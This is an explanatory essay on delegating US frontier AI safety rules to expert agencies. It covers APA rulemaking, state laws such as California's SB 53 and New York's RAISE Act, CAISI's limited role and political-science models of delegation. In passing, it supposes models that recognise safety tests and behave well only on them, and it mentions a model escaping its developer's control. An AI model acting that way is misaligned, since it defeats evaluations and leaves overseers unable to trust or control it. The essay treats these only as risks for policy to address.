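# Delegating AI Safety Rules to Expert Agencies in the United States

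## How US agencies make binding rules, and who sets AI safety rules today

Congress usually leaves technical safety standards to agencies with specialist staff. It passes a statute that sets an aim and gives an agency the power to write the detailed rules. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency limits air pollutants, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, seat belts and airbags. These rules bind companies much as a statute does, and companies that break them face penalties.

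Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mainly argue that AI changes too quickly for Congress, which can take years to pass or amend a law. Developers release new models every few months, and a test that identifies dangerous models one year may be useless the next. Critics doubt that unelected officials should hold so much power over a major industry, and some doubt that an agency would keep up any better. No federal agency has this power over frontier models today, so the example here is a hypothetical rule requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release.

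### From statute to lawsuit

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, "in the manner that the Secretary of Commerce prescribes by rule." The quoted words are a delegation, a statute's grant of authority to an agency to make decisions, including rules with the force of law. Congress has decided that developers must test, but has left the agency to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, which tests are acceptable, and how long before release developers must run them. The agency's freedom to make these choices is its discretion. Congress can narrow it, for instance by naming biological weapons and cyberattacks as the only dangers to test for. The Secretary would then have less room to abuse the power, but also to respond if a different danger emerged.

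To set the tests, the Secretary must follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act. The standard procedure under the APA is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons.

Commerce Department staff would first draft a proposal, for example one requiring every developer to run a fixed set of biology and hacking tests and send in the results 30 days before release. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Executive Office of the President, reviews the draft before publication and the final version later. The department then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites the statute that gives it the power to act.

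Anyone may now submit data and arguments, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days for this. A developer might submit evidence that the biology tests measure textbook knowledge rather than the ability to help someone in a laboratory. A security researcher might object that 30 days is too short for officials to check anything. The department may side with one commenter against a thousand others, but it has to answer the significant points.

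The department publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule may differ from the proposal, but if commenters could not have anticipated the changes, a court can require the department to give new notice. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. Congress can still cancel it by a joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Under the APA, amending or repealing a rule takes the same procedure as making it, which matters a good deal for AI. If the hacking test becomes outdated, replacing it requires another proposal and another round of comments, unless the department has good cause to skip them or included a faster way to update the test in the original rule.

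Then a developer sues. The APA directs courts to set aside a rule if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. The developer argues that the department had no power to require tests of models that only the developer's own employees use, because the statute refers to "releasing" a model. It also argues that the hacking test is a poor guide to real danger.

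Courts treat these claims differently. The dispute over "releasing" is about what the statute means. On such questions, judges no longer have to defer to the agency, or accept its judgment in place of their own, merely because the word is ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine that required this, called Chevron deference, in 2024. The dispute over the hacking test is about evidence and policy, so the court applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which checks that the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons for its choice. A judge who would have picked another test should still uphold the department's choice if its reasons are reasonable.

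This check still has some force. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's repeal of a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to install automatic belts that owners could easily detach, and NHTSA concluded that the requirement would bring little benefit. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court held that it had to do so and explain its decision. An agency that loses like this can usually try again with better reasons, though this takes more time.

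### What an AI safety rule has to settle

The imagined statute takes one sentence. A workable rule under it would have to settle at least four matters:

- Which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The alternative is to measure what a model can do, which comes closer to the actual concern but requires somebody to test the model before knowing whether the rule covers it.
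- Which tests count. This includes who runs them, what result is worrying and what a developer must do about a worrying result.
- What the developer must report, to whom and how quickly, both before release and after something goes wrong.
- When a regulator may order a correction or a halt, on what evidence, and whether a court must agree first.

Some of these matters need updating more often than others. Tests and compute thresholds depend on the state of the technology and may need revision every year. The power to halt a release depends mainly on how much coercion a legislature wants to allow, and new models do not change that nearly as fast. A legislature could therefore sensibly delegate the choice of tests while keeping the conditions for a halt in the statute.

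### The state laws

Today's binding AI safety rules come from the states. California enacted the country's first frontier AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a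 single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 lets each developer decide which tests count. The developer's framework must describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the state does not prescribe the thresholds. A developer that openly states a lax threshold and keeps to it would seem to have complied. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, publicly justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and make no materially false or misleading statement about the risks. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models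 it uses internally, by default every three months.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The law does not give state officials the power to approve a model before release.

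New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Incident reports are due sooner than in California, within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had sought $10 million and $30 million, as Skadden notes. Courts may also issue injunctions against violations.

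The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York has in effect begun the arrangement that many people propose for the whole country, in which a statute sets the main duties and an office can add detail. This arrangement has no track record yet.

Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and also due to take effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits add a check on what developers say about themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that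 safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose.

Federal law could preempt, or displace, all three state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act. Broadly preempting the state laws would most likely take an act of Congress.

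### The federal position

The federal body closest to the subject is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that directed all agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which is probably why the name changed. The abbreviation CAISI remains common.

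CAISI appears to have no power to make binding rules. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its official tasks, which include helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Nothing on the list involves issuing rules, granting licenses or imposing penalties. This is also the stated policy. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of AI models in 2025, "We're not going to regulate it."

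Some of CAISI's work resembles rulemaking. For example, NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISI's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. But the finished document will be guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

CAISI's own position is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the center in statute, with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. The center currently receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff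 at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Such a statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but CAISI could bind companies only if Congress also delegated it that power.

The other part of the federal position is the executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

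This order's subject is fairly close to that of the imagined testing rule, but its legal effect is very different because developers can decline to take part. Under its express terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. Its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and outsiders can hardly comment on them because they are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of September 10. A bolder order could not have gone much further by itself, because a President cannot give an agency power over private companies without a basis in statute or the Constitution. Senator Josh Hawley responded to the June order by urging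 Congress to pass a bill, written with Senator Richard Blumenthal, that would make federal reviews of advanced AI mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

In the autumn, the White House and some of the leading companies issued another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward a self-regulation standard but finds that it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance open. Such promises are hard to monitor. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News noted that by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing it.

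Congress has passed no frontier-safety statute as of early December 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictive AI legislation, and Democrats plan many AI bills for when they take control in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). They will hold both chambers, but Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unpassed, including the FRONTIER Act,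 will lapse unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

For now, developers choose most of the tests, and state legislatures have set most of the thresholds and deadlines. The new Congress could keep this arrangement, write detailed rules into a statute, or delegate them to CAISI or another agency. Who should write and revise such rules, and under what checks?

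## Why legislatures delegate: the models and the evidence

Political scientists usually explain delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control. An agency knows more than the legislature about how a rule will work in practice, so it can choose a better one. But its officials may want a different result from the legislature, and the more discretion they have, the more their preferences shape policy. Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes this trade-off for a legislature that can either make policy alone or hand authority to a better-informed agent. A small model is enough to calculate the trade-off.

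### The model in numbers

Picture a scale that measures how strict AI safety testing turns out to be in practice. Congress wants an outcome of 0. Positive numbers are stricter than Congress wants, and negative numbers are laxer. The outcome depends on the rule and on events that Congress cannot foresee when it writes the statute:

outcome = policy + shock

The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R, so R measures Congress's uncertainty. A negative shock might be that models learn to recognize the required tests and behave well only on them, so a rule that looks strict is lax in practice. A positive shock might be that the tests take months longer than expected and hold up harmless models.

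The legislature's ideal outcome is 0 and the agency's is b, so b is the preference gap between them. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its own ideal, so a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1. Only the agency sees the shock before choosing the policy.

If Congress writes a fixed rule into the statute, its best choice is a policy of 0, because the shocks average zero. The outcome then equals the shock, and the average squared shock is R²/3.

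If Congress delegates fully, the agency cancels out the shock by setting the policy at b minus the shock. The outcome is always b, so Congress loses b² every time. Delegation replaces an unpredictable error with a constant one, which makes Congress better off if b is less than about 0.58 times R.

Congress can also delegate with a limit. Suppose the agency wants more strictness than Congress does, and the statute lets it choose any policy up to a cap. The best cap is R − b, which is 2 when R = 3 and b = 1. After a shock of −2, the agency would like a policy of 3, but the cap holds it to 2 and the outcome is 0, which is what Congress wants. After a shock of −3, the outcome is −1, which is laxer than either side wants. After any shock above −1, the cap makes no difference and the agency gets its preferred outcome of 1.

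The cap therefore matters in a third of cases, or a fraction b/R in general. In those cases the outcomes are spread evenly between −b and b, so the average loss is b²/3, compared with b² in all other cases. The average loss over all cases is b² − 2b³/(3R), for any b up to R.

| Congress's average loss | R = 3, b = 1 | R = 3, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statutory rule | 3 | 3 |
| Full delegation | 1 | 4 |
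| Delegation with the best cap | 0.78 | 2.22 |

When the preference gap is 2, full delegation is worse than a fixed rule, but capped delegation is still better. This advantage disappears only when the gap, b, reaches R. The best cap is then 0, and the agency always chooses it, which amounts to a fixed rule. In this model, distrust of an agency is usually a reason to limit its power rather than to deny it any. Congress has written limits of this kind. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) cites a law that keeps farm price supports between 60% and 90% of "parity", a benchmark price.

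A cap can be useful even if it isn't exactly right. If Congress sets it at 2 because it expects a preference gap of 1, and the gap turns out to be 2, the average loss is 2.5, still less than under the fixed rule. The loss is larger if Congress misjudges the direction of the gap. If the agency's ideal outcome is −2, so it wants much laxer testing than Congress does, a cap on strictness never affects it and the loss is 4. Congress would need a minimum standard instead. This could happen with AI, since the Commerce Secretary has said that they oppose regulating models. Agency heads largely take their preferences from the President, so the direction can also reverse after an election. A statute meant to last through several presidencies might need both a minimum and a maximum.

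So far, we have assumed that the agency's rule always takes effect. Now suppose that a court strikes it down with probability q, which leaves no rule at all and a loss of 6. With b = 1, the expected loss from capped delegation is 0.78(1 − q) + 6q. This reaches 3, the loss from the fixed rule, when q is about 0.43. With b = 2, the break-even probability is only 0.21. These results depend heavily on the assumed loss of 6. If having no rule instead meant a loss of 12, the break-even probability for b = 1 would fall to 0.20. The more dangerous it would be to have no rule, the more Congress should care whether the agency's rule would survive in court.

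It is less clear that legislatures respond to courts in this way. Walters and Ash (2023) studied enforcement of the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a legislature may not give away its legislative power. They found that enforcement can reduce later delegation, but only weakly, both in absolute terms and compared with other influences. However, their study concerns the grant of power itself, while the calculation above concerns a rule the agency makes under that grant.

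### Expertise, delay and control

This model leaves out a good deal. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined which results in the literature depend on the usual assumptions. They found that surprisingly few depend on legislators being averse to risk, which the squared loss implies. Far more depend on the assumption that the uncertainty is the same whatever policy the agency chooses.

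In the model above, an agency that sees the shock knows what every possible rule would do, but real expertise is rarely so general. Officials who have run hacking tests for a year know how those tests perform, but may know little about what a licensing system or a liability rule would do. Their knowledge is probably most useful for adjusting a type of rule they already operate, and may give them only a small advantage over Congress in choosing between types.

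The model also assumes that the agency already has expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would acquire it. In their model, officials can work to gain knowledge that is valuable mainly in their current job. Discretion to use that knowledge rewards officials who care about policy for acquiring it, but gives no such incentive to officials who are indifferent to policy. Job security also encourages learning, because officials need time to benefit from what they learn.

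The drawback is that the experts who stay are those with strong views. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can sustain expertise only if it accepts that the expertise will be political, and that "neutral competence" does not fit officials' incentives. Expert officials therefore tend to want different policies from the legislature. If this model is right, policy-minded specialists have less reason to build a career at CAISI, which writes only voluntary guidance, than at a body with rulemaking power. Giving CAISI that power might improve its expertise but would also attract people with firm opinions on how dangerous AI is.

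Congress can also acquire expertise. In Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* (2001), a legislature whose preferences differ more from the agency's learns more about policy and therefore delegates less. So Congress's ignorance is partly its own choice. It could hire more technical staff if it distrusted the agency enough, but it would still have to pass a new law whenever the right rule changed.

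Callander and Krehbiel's *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (2014) models a legislature that may be too divided to update the law as conditions change. Delegation helps because an agency can adjust policy without assembling a new majority in Congress. This argument does not depend on expertise, so it could justify delegation even if members of Congress understood AI perfectly well, provided that the agency can act quickly.

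Drift can change which option is best. In the earlier example, suppose that a few years of AI progress double R from 3 to 6. The loss from the fixed rule rises from 3 to 12, while the loss from full delegation to an agency with b = 1 stays at 1. A cap of 2, which was the best choice under the old conditions, now produces a loss of about 2.39, which is far better than the fixed rule but worse than full delegation. Limits on an agency can therefore go out of date too, and Congress may be just as unable to revise them. For AI, this is a reason to avoid tying an agency's power to a fixed list of tests or a fixed amount of computation.

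Congress can also control an agency by setting the procedures it must follow. These procedures address bureaucratic drift, the movement of policy away from what the lawmakers who passed the statute wanted. Drift is possible because reversing an agency by statute normally requires the House, the Senate and the President to agree. An agency can therefore move policy some way toward its own ideal as long as at least one of the three prefers the new policy to the old one.

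McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that Congress limits drift in advance by setting the procedures an agency must follow. As Epstein and O'Halloran explain, a statute can favor certain groups by specifying whom the agency must consult, what it must report and which criteria it must weigh. Even without knowing which AI safety test is best, lawmakers could require the agency to consult biosecurity specialists, publish its reasons for accepting a test, and have an outside auditor review its work.

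Procedures also save Congress from having to watch the agency constantly. McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for affected groups to complain. Fire alarm oversight takes little effort, but it depends on people knowing when something is wrong. An AI developer will notice immediately if a rule delays its product, but members of the public will probably not notice if an agency accepts a weak test, especially if the results are secret. Congress would therefore tend to hear about excessive strictness more reliably than about laxity, unless the statute also gave independent researchers enough information to raise the alarm.

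It is hard to tell whether Congress's control of agencies works. Weingast and Moran pointed out that Congress would rarely punish agencies if it had no influence over them, but also if its threats were so effective that agencies always complied. A lack of hearings or budget cuts is consistent with both explanations.

Congress can also leave the details to courts. A statute could require developers to take "reasonable care" and let judges decide in individual lawsuits what that means. Stephenson (2006), in *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, models a risk-averse legislator choosing between an agency and a court. Agencies tend to be consistent across issues at any one time but to change as administrations change, while courts tend to be more stable over time but less consistent across issues, because different judges decide them differently. A legislator who mainly fears a reversal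 after the next election has some reason to prefer courts, and one who wants a coherent set of rules has reason to prefer an agency.

This option is common. According to *Legislating for Litigation*, a California Law Review article, 67% of civil actions in federal district courts in 2017 involved claims under statutes, and private parties brought more than 95% of those. The article links the growth of such lawsuits since the late 1960s partly to divided government and party polarization. The weakness for frontier AI is that suits for damages usually follow harm, while a testing rule is supposed to prevent it.

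### What legislatures actually do

*How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies* (Clouser McCann and Shipan, 2021) examined significant laws from 1947 to 2016, using text searches and a database of agencies' regulatory activity. More than 99% of the laws contained delegation, and the number of agencies receiving power in each law grew over time. The simple model roughly predicts such widespread delegation, since some limited delegation beats a fixed rule unless the preference gap is very large. But a law that delegates one minor detail counts the same in the 99% figure as a law that hands over an entire policy.

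Epstein and O'Halloran tried to measure how much discretion Congress gives the executive branch. They used *Congressional Quarterly* summaries of 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992 to calculate the share of each law's provisions that gave the executive branch discretion. They then reduced that share in proportion to how many of 14 types of constraint the law contained, such as reporting duties, spending limits, required hearings and expiry dates. For example, if 30% of a law's provisions delegate and it contains 7 of the 14 constraints, its discretion score is 15%.

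The average score was 18%. Only nine laws scored above 50%, and 25 scored zero. About half of the laws included time limits on the delegated power, and nearly 80% added rulemaking requirements beyond those of the Administrative Procedure Act. Over the whole period, the rate of delegation stayed fairly constant while the constraints increased, which is evidence against the view that Congress delegates more and more power and neglects to oversee its use.

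The 25 laws with a score of zero differ from the 99% figure mostly because of method, since summaries leave out small delegations that a search of the full text will find. For instance, Epstein and O'Halloran classed the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 as delegating nothing, although its text lets the Treasury Secretary decide how and when banks may receive tax payments. Both findings can be true, because Congress nearly always delegates but on some subjects delegates very little of importance.

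Tax law is the clearest example of Congress delegating little. Only three of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 delegated substantive authority. Laws on air quality, health research and defense had some of the highest discretion scores. Epstein and O'Halloran also found that Congress gave more discretion on more complex subjects, which supports the expertise explanation. However, they measured complexity mainly by how many hearings the relevant congressional committee held, and a committee may hold many hearings because its subject is technical, popular or controversial.

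The preference gap mattered too. When different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, laws gave about 4 percentage points less discretion, a noticeable drop relative to the 18% average. This estimate accounts for complexity and committee politics. The index is rough, though, because it weights every provision equally. A power to halt the release of an AI model would count the same as a power to design a reporting form.

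Researchers can compare how different state legislatures handle the same problem, which they cannot do by studying Congress alone. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler 2001) examines laws on medical care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, that 48 states passed in 1995 and 1996. All the states were dealing with the same program and similar cost pressures. The paper counts the new words each state added to its laws, on the theory that longer laws leave agencies less discretion. The totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California.

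To justify measuring laws by their length, the study compares two laws on managed care. Alaska's law has about 600 words and mostly requires the agency to start at least two pilot projects. Massachusetts's law has more than 3,000 words and specifies who should be enrolled, who could be refused and how the agency should notify people. But a law may be long simply because it covers more topics. The study partly adjusts for this by including each state's Medicaid spending.

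Their main results cover 38 states outside the South. Legislatures wrote more detailed laws when one party controlled both chambers and the governor belonged to the other, but only if legislators earned more than about $11,000 a year. The authors used pay as a rough measure of whether legislators have the time and skill to write them. For a legislature paying $30,000, the estimates imply that this division of control added about 43,000 words compared with unified government. Where such a legislature could veto agency rules, it wrote about 25,500 fewer words, presumably because it had another way to control the agency. The authors found no support for the theory in the southern states, where they had expected weaker effects because the parties differed less.

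The salary of the state's top health official, used as a proxy for the agency's professionalism, had no detectable relationship with how detailed the laws were. The proxy is crude, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that legislatures give better-qualified agencies more discretion.

Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002) extends the argument to 19 parliamentary democracies. They conclude that the level of detail in laws varies systematically and can be predicted from political conditions. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than those between states because drafting traditions also differ, but they do suggest that the United States does not delegate unusually often. Legal Planet's *Does the US have a delegation problem* (2019) reports a comparison of American and Canadian law that found much more delegation in Canada, and adds that Congress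 gives agencies unusually detailed instructions.

Even critics of delegation accept that some details belong with agencies. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), which advocates less delegation by Congress, examined the statutes behind major regulations from two separate years and argues that Congress can write detailed laws and often has. But it also finds that Congress rarely sets standards that require technical factfinding, such as the maximum concentration of lead in drinking water. The group's objection therefore applies more strongly to vague goals than to technical measurements. In *A database to track the administrative state like never before*, it classifies 37% of more than 56,000 delegations cited in federal regulations as general grants of power.

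Political conditions will favor detailed statutes once Democrats control both chambers in January 2027. Members of Congress are full-time, well-paid legislators, and they cannot veto agency rules on their own because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. In the states, this combination went with the longest laws. But the President can veto a bill, and Huber and colleagues note that this is the situation in which a chief executive most wants to avoid detailed legislation. If Congress and the President do agree on an AI law, its level of detail may reflect their distrust of each other as much as the needs of the subject.

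### How well the model fits AI

The case for delegation depends on the agency knowing something that Congress does not. Suppose the agency learns the shock only some of the time. When it does not, an agency with b = 1 produces a loss of 4, compared with 3 under the fixed rule, because it faces the same uncertainty as Congress and also aims for its own preferred outcome. With R = 3, full delegation beats the fixed rule only if the agency learns the shock more than a third of the time. With the cap of 2, the threshold is about 31%.

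A federal AI agency would probably know more than Congress does, but less than the companies. Developers see their models months before anyone else, and CAISI has little money. An agency that depends on developers for its facts may also adopt their view of which rules are reasonable. So if Congress delegates rulemaking power, it probably also needs to give the agency access to models, the power to demand test results, and enough staff to understand them. Otherwise, Congress would be delegating to an agency whose preferences differ from its own without gaining much expertise.

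The assumption of a single scale from lax to strict is also doubtful. An agency might agree with Congress about how much testing to require but disagree about whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download, or whether to exempt small companies. Congress can decide separately how much to delegate on each issue. Uncertainty is high about which tests to require, and the disagreement may be modest, as in the case where R = 3 and b = 1. When the issue is the power to halt a release, what Congress wants may be fairly predictable while the disagreement is large. If R = 1 and b = 2, the loss is 0.33 under a fixed rule and 4 under full delegation, and no cap improves on the fixed rule because b is larger than R. The preference gap, as well as the pace of technical change, is therefore a reason to treat tests and halts differently in the statute.

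Another problem is that the squared loss treats a rule that is too lax by 2 as exactly as bad as one that is too strict by 2. If the danger is a mass-casualty attack, many people would consider laxity much worse. A cap on strictness matters most after large negative shocks, when the tests are failing and the agency wants to respond forcefully. In the earlier example, policy after the worst shock was laxer than even Congress wanted. If laxity is the greater danger, the best cap is looser than the model's formula gives, or the statute should let the agency exceed the cap temporarily in an emergency. People who worry more about lost innovation or government overreach would draw the opposite conclusion, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two views.

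Another explanation is that legislators delegate to avoid blame. They take credit for promising safety and leave the agency to impose the costs. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argues that this breaks the link between a legislator's vote and the law that people must obey. If blame avoidance is the motive, Congress might delegate AI safety even to an agency with no useful expertise, simply because every specific rule would anger somebody.

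Epstein and O'Halloran reply that Congress writes detailed laws on contentious subjects such as taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. A Congress that delegated only to escape hard choices would hand these over first. Lavertu (2013) found that in major laws from 1947 to 1992, issues that typically receive little public attention had 48% more delegating provisions, by one measure, than issues that receive a lot. This fits poorly with the blame explanation, because legislators have most to fear when the public is watching. But it does not refute that explanation, since the burdens a law imposes may be easiest to hide on obscure subjects.

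The two explanations are also harder to separate than this exchange suggests. Epstein and O'Halloran's example of sensible delegation is airline safety, where politicians get little credit when planes land safely and a lot of criticism when one crashes. They treat this lack of political reward, along with the need for expertise, as a reason to delegate, which is fairly close to saying that politicians delegate to avoid blame. The politics of AI safety are unattractive in the same way, since well-organized companies bear the costs and a scattered public gets the benefits. But Congress and the executive branch largely agree on the goal of airline safety, which is not true of AI, and a crash is easy to detect, while a dangerous model that passed a poor test may go unnoticed for a long time.

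Both explanations assume that Congress passes a law. It has not passed one on frontier AI, and doing nothing also avoids blame, at least until something goes badly wrong. After a serious incident, delegation would be a quick way for Congress to act, whatever its motive. The text of the statute would partly indicate which motive it had. Legislators who wanted expertise would have reason to name the risks they want reduced, leave the technical choices open and require the agency to report what it finds. If they mainly wanted to avoid blame, they could tell an agency to make AI "safe" and leave it to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost.

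## Whether rules made by unelected experts are legitimate

An agency might write better AI safety rules than Congress and still have no right to impose them. A rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as binding even when they would have chosen a different one. In a democracy, the usual reason is that they had a say or can vote out the people who decided, but nobody elects the staff of an agency such as the Commerce Department.

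### The case against broad delegation

The democratic objection to delegation has three steps:

- Rules that bind private conduct need the consent of elected lawmakers.
- An agency's choices lack that consent.
- Congress must therefore make the main choices itself.

Justice Gorsuch (2019) defends the need for consent in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, a case about a 2006 law on registering sex offenders. Congress wrote more than 20 pages of rules for people convicted after the law passed. For the roughly 500,000 people with earlier convictions, it let the Attorney General decide whether and how the rules applied. Successive Attorneys General decided differently, and Herman Gundy faced ten more years in prison under one of their decisions. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three.

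Gorsuch argues that the people gave Congress alone the power to make rules that limit their liberty, so Congress cannot pass this power on. His dissent quotes John Locke: "nobody else can say other men shall make laws for them." He also argues that the legislative process keeps laws few and stable and gives minorities a chance to block bills aimed at them, because a bill has to pass two chambers with different electorates and then get the President's signature or survive a veto. These protections are lost, in his view, if an official can make the rules alone.

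Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, reject this use of the Constitution. They argue that a statutory grant of authority never transfers legislative power, because officials who act within its terms are exercising executive power. In their view, Congress would give away its legislative power only if it let somebody else vote on bills. According to *Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, most modern readers of Locke instead take legislative power to mean the power to make rules for society. The dispute is partly about terminology, and a testing rule constrains a developer equally under either definition. But it means that critics have to explain why a vote to authorize an agency is not enough consent.

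Schoenbrod objects that delegation breaks the link between a legislator's vote and the law. His objection rests on a contrast between statutes that prohibit conduct and statutes that list goals, often conflicting ones, and leave an agency to reconcile them. A member of Congress who votes to make AI "safe while promoting innovation" has taken no position on any particular model. The Cato Institute's *Power Without Responsibility*, a review of Schoenbrod's 1993 book, summarizes his conclusion that delegation is both bad constitutional law and bad policy.

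The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw replies in *Prodelegation* (1985) that voters can also judge their representatives for passing vague laws, and that if voters keep reelecting those representatives, it is hard to see why they are unrepresented. This point is fair but limited, because voters learn from a vote to delegate that their representative trusts the agency, but learn very little about how much risk the representative would accept.

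Senator Eric Schmitt draws the strongest conclusion about what Congress must do itself. He chaired the Post-Chevron Working Group, which twenty Republican senators formed after the end of Chevron deference, though its report presents only his views. In *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report*, Schmitt (2025) attacks what he calls the core thesis of the administrative state, that only "unaccountable bureaucratic elites" have the skill to write a modern state's rules. He says legislators should put numbers, dates and trade-offs into statutes. He also proposes a constitutional amendment that would bar each branch from exercising another's powers, and expects it to forbid delegating "all but the most minute details".

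To show how far lawmaking has moved to agencies, Schmitt notes that 101 agencies have each published at least 50 final rules since 2000, while Congress sent the President only 27 bills in 2023. This comparison is weak because 50 rules since 2000 is about two a year, and most rules are small. *The Once and Future Legislature* (Bull, 2025), the Pacific Legal Foundation's study of statutory detail, reports that only about 50 to 100 of the 3,000 to 4,000 rules federal agencies issue each year count as "major".

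Gorsuch would allow more delegation than Schmitt. Under the approach in his dissent, Congress could still choose a policy and let officials "fill up the details", even many details, or find the facts that trigger a rule. An agency could probably choose tests for AI models on those terms, but it might not be able to under Schmitt's amendment.

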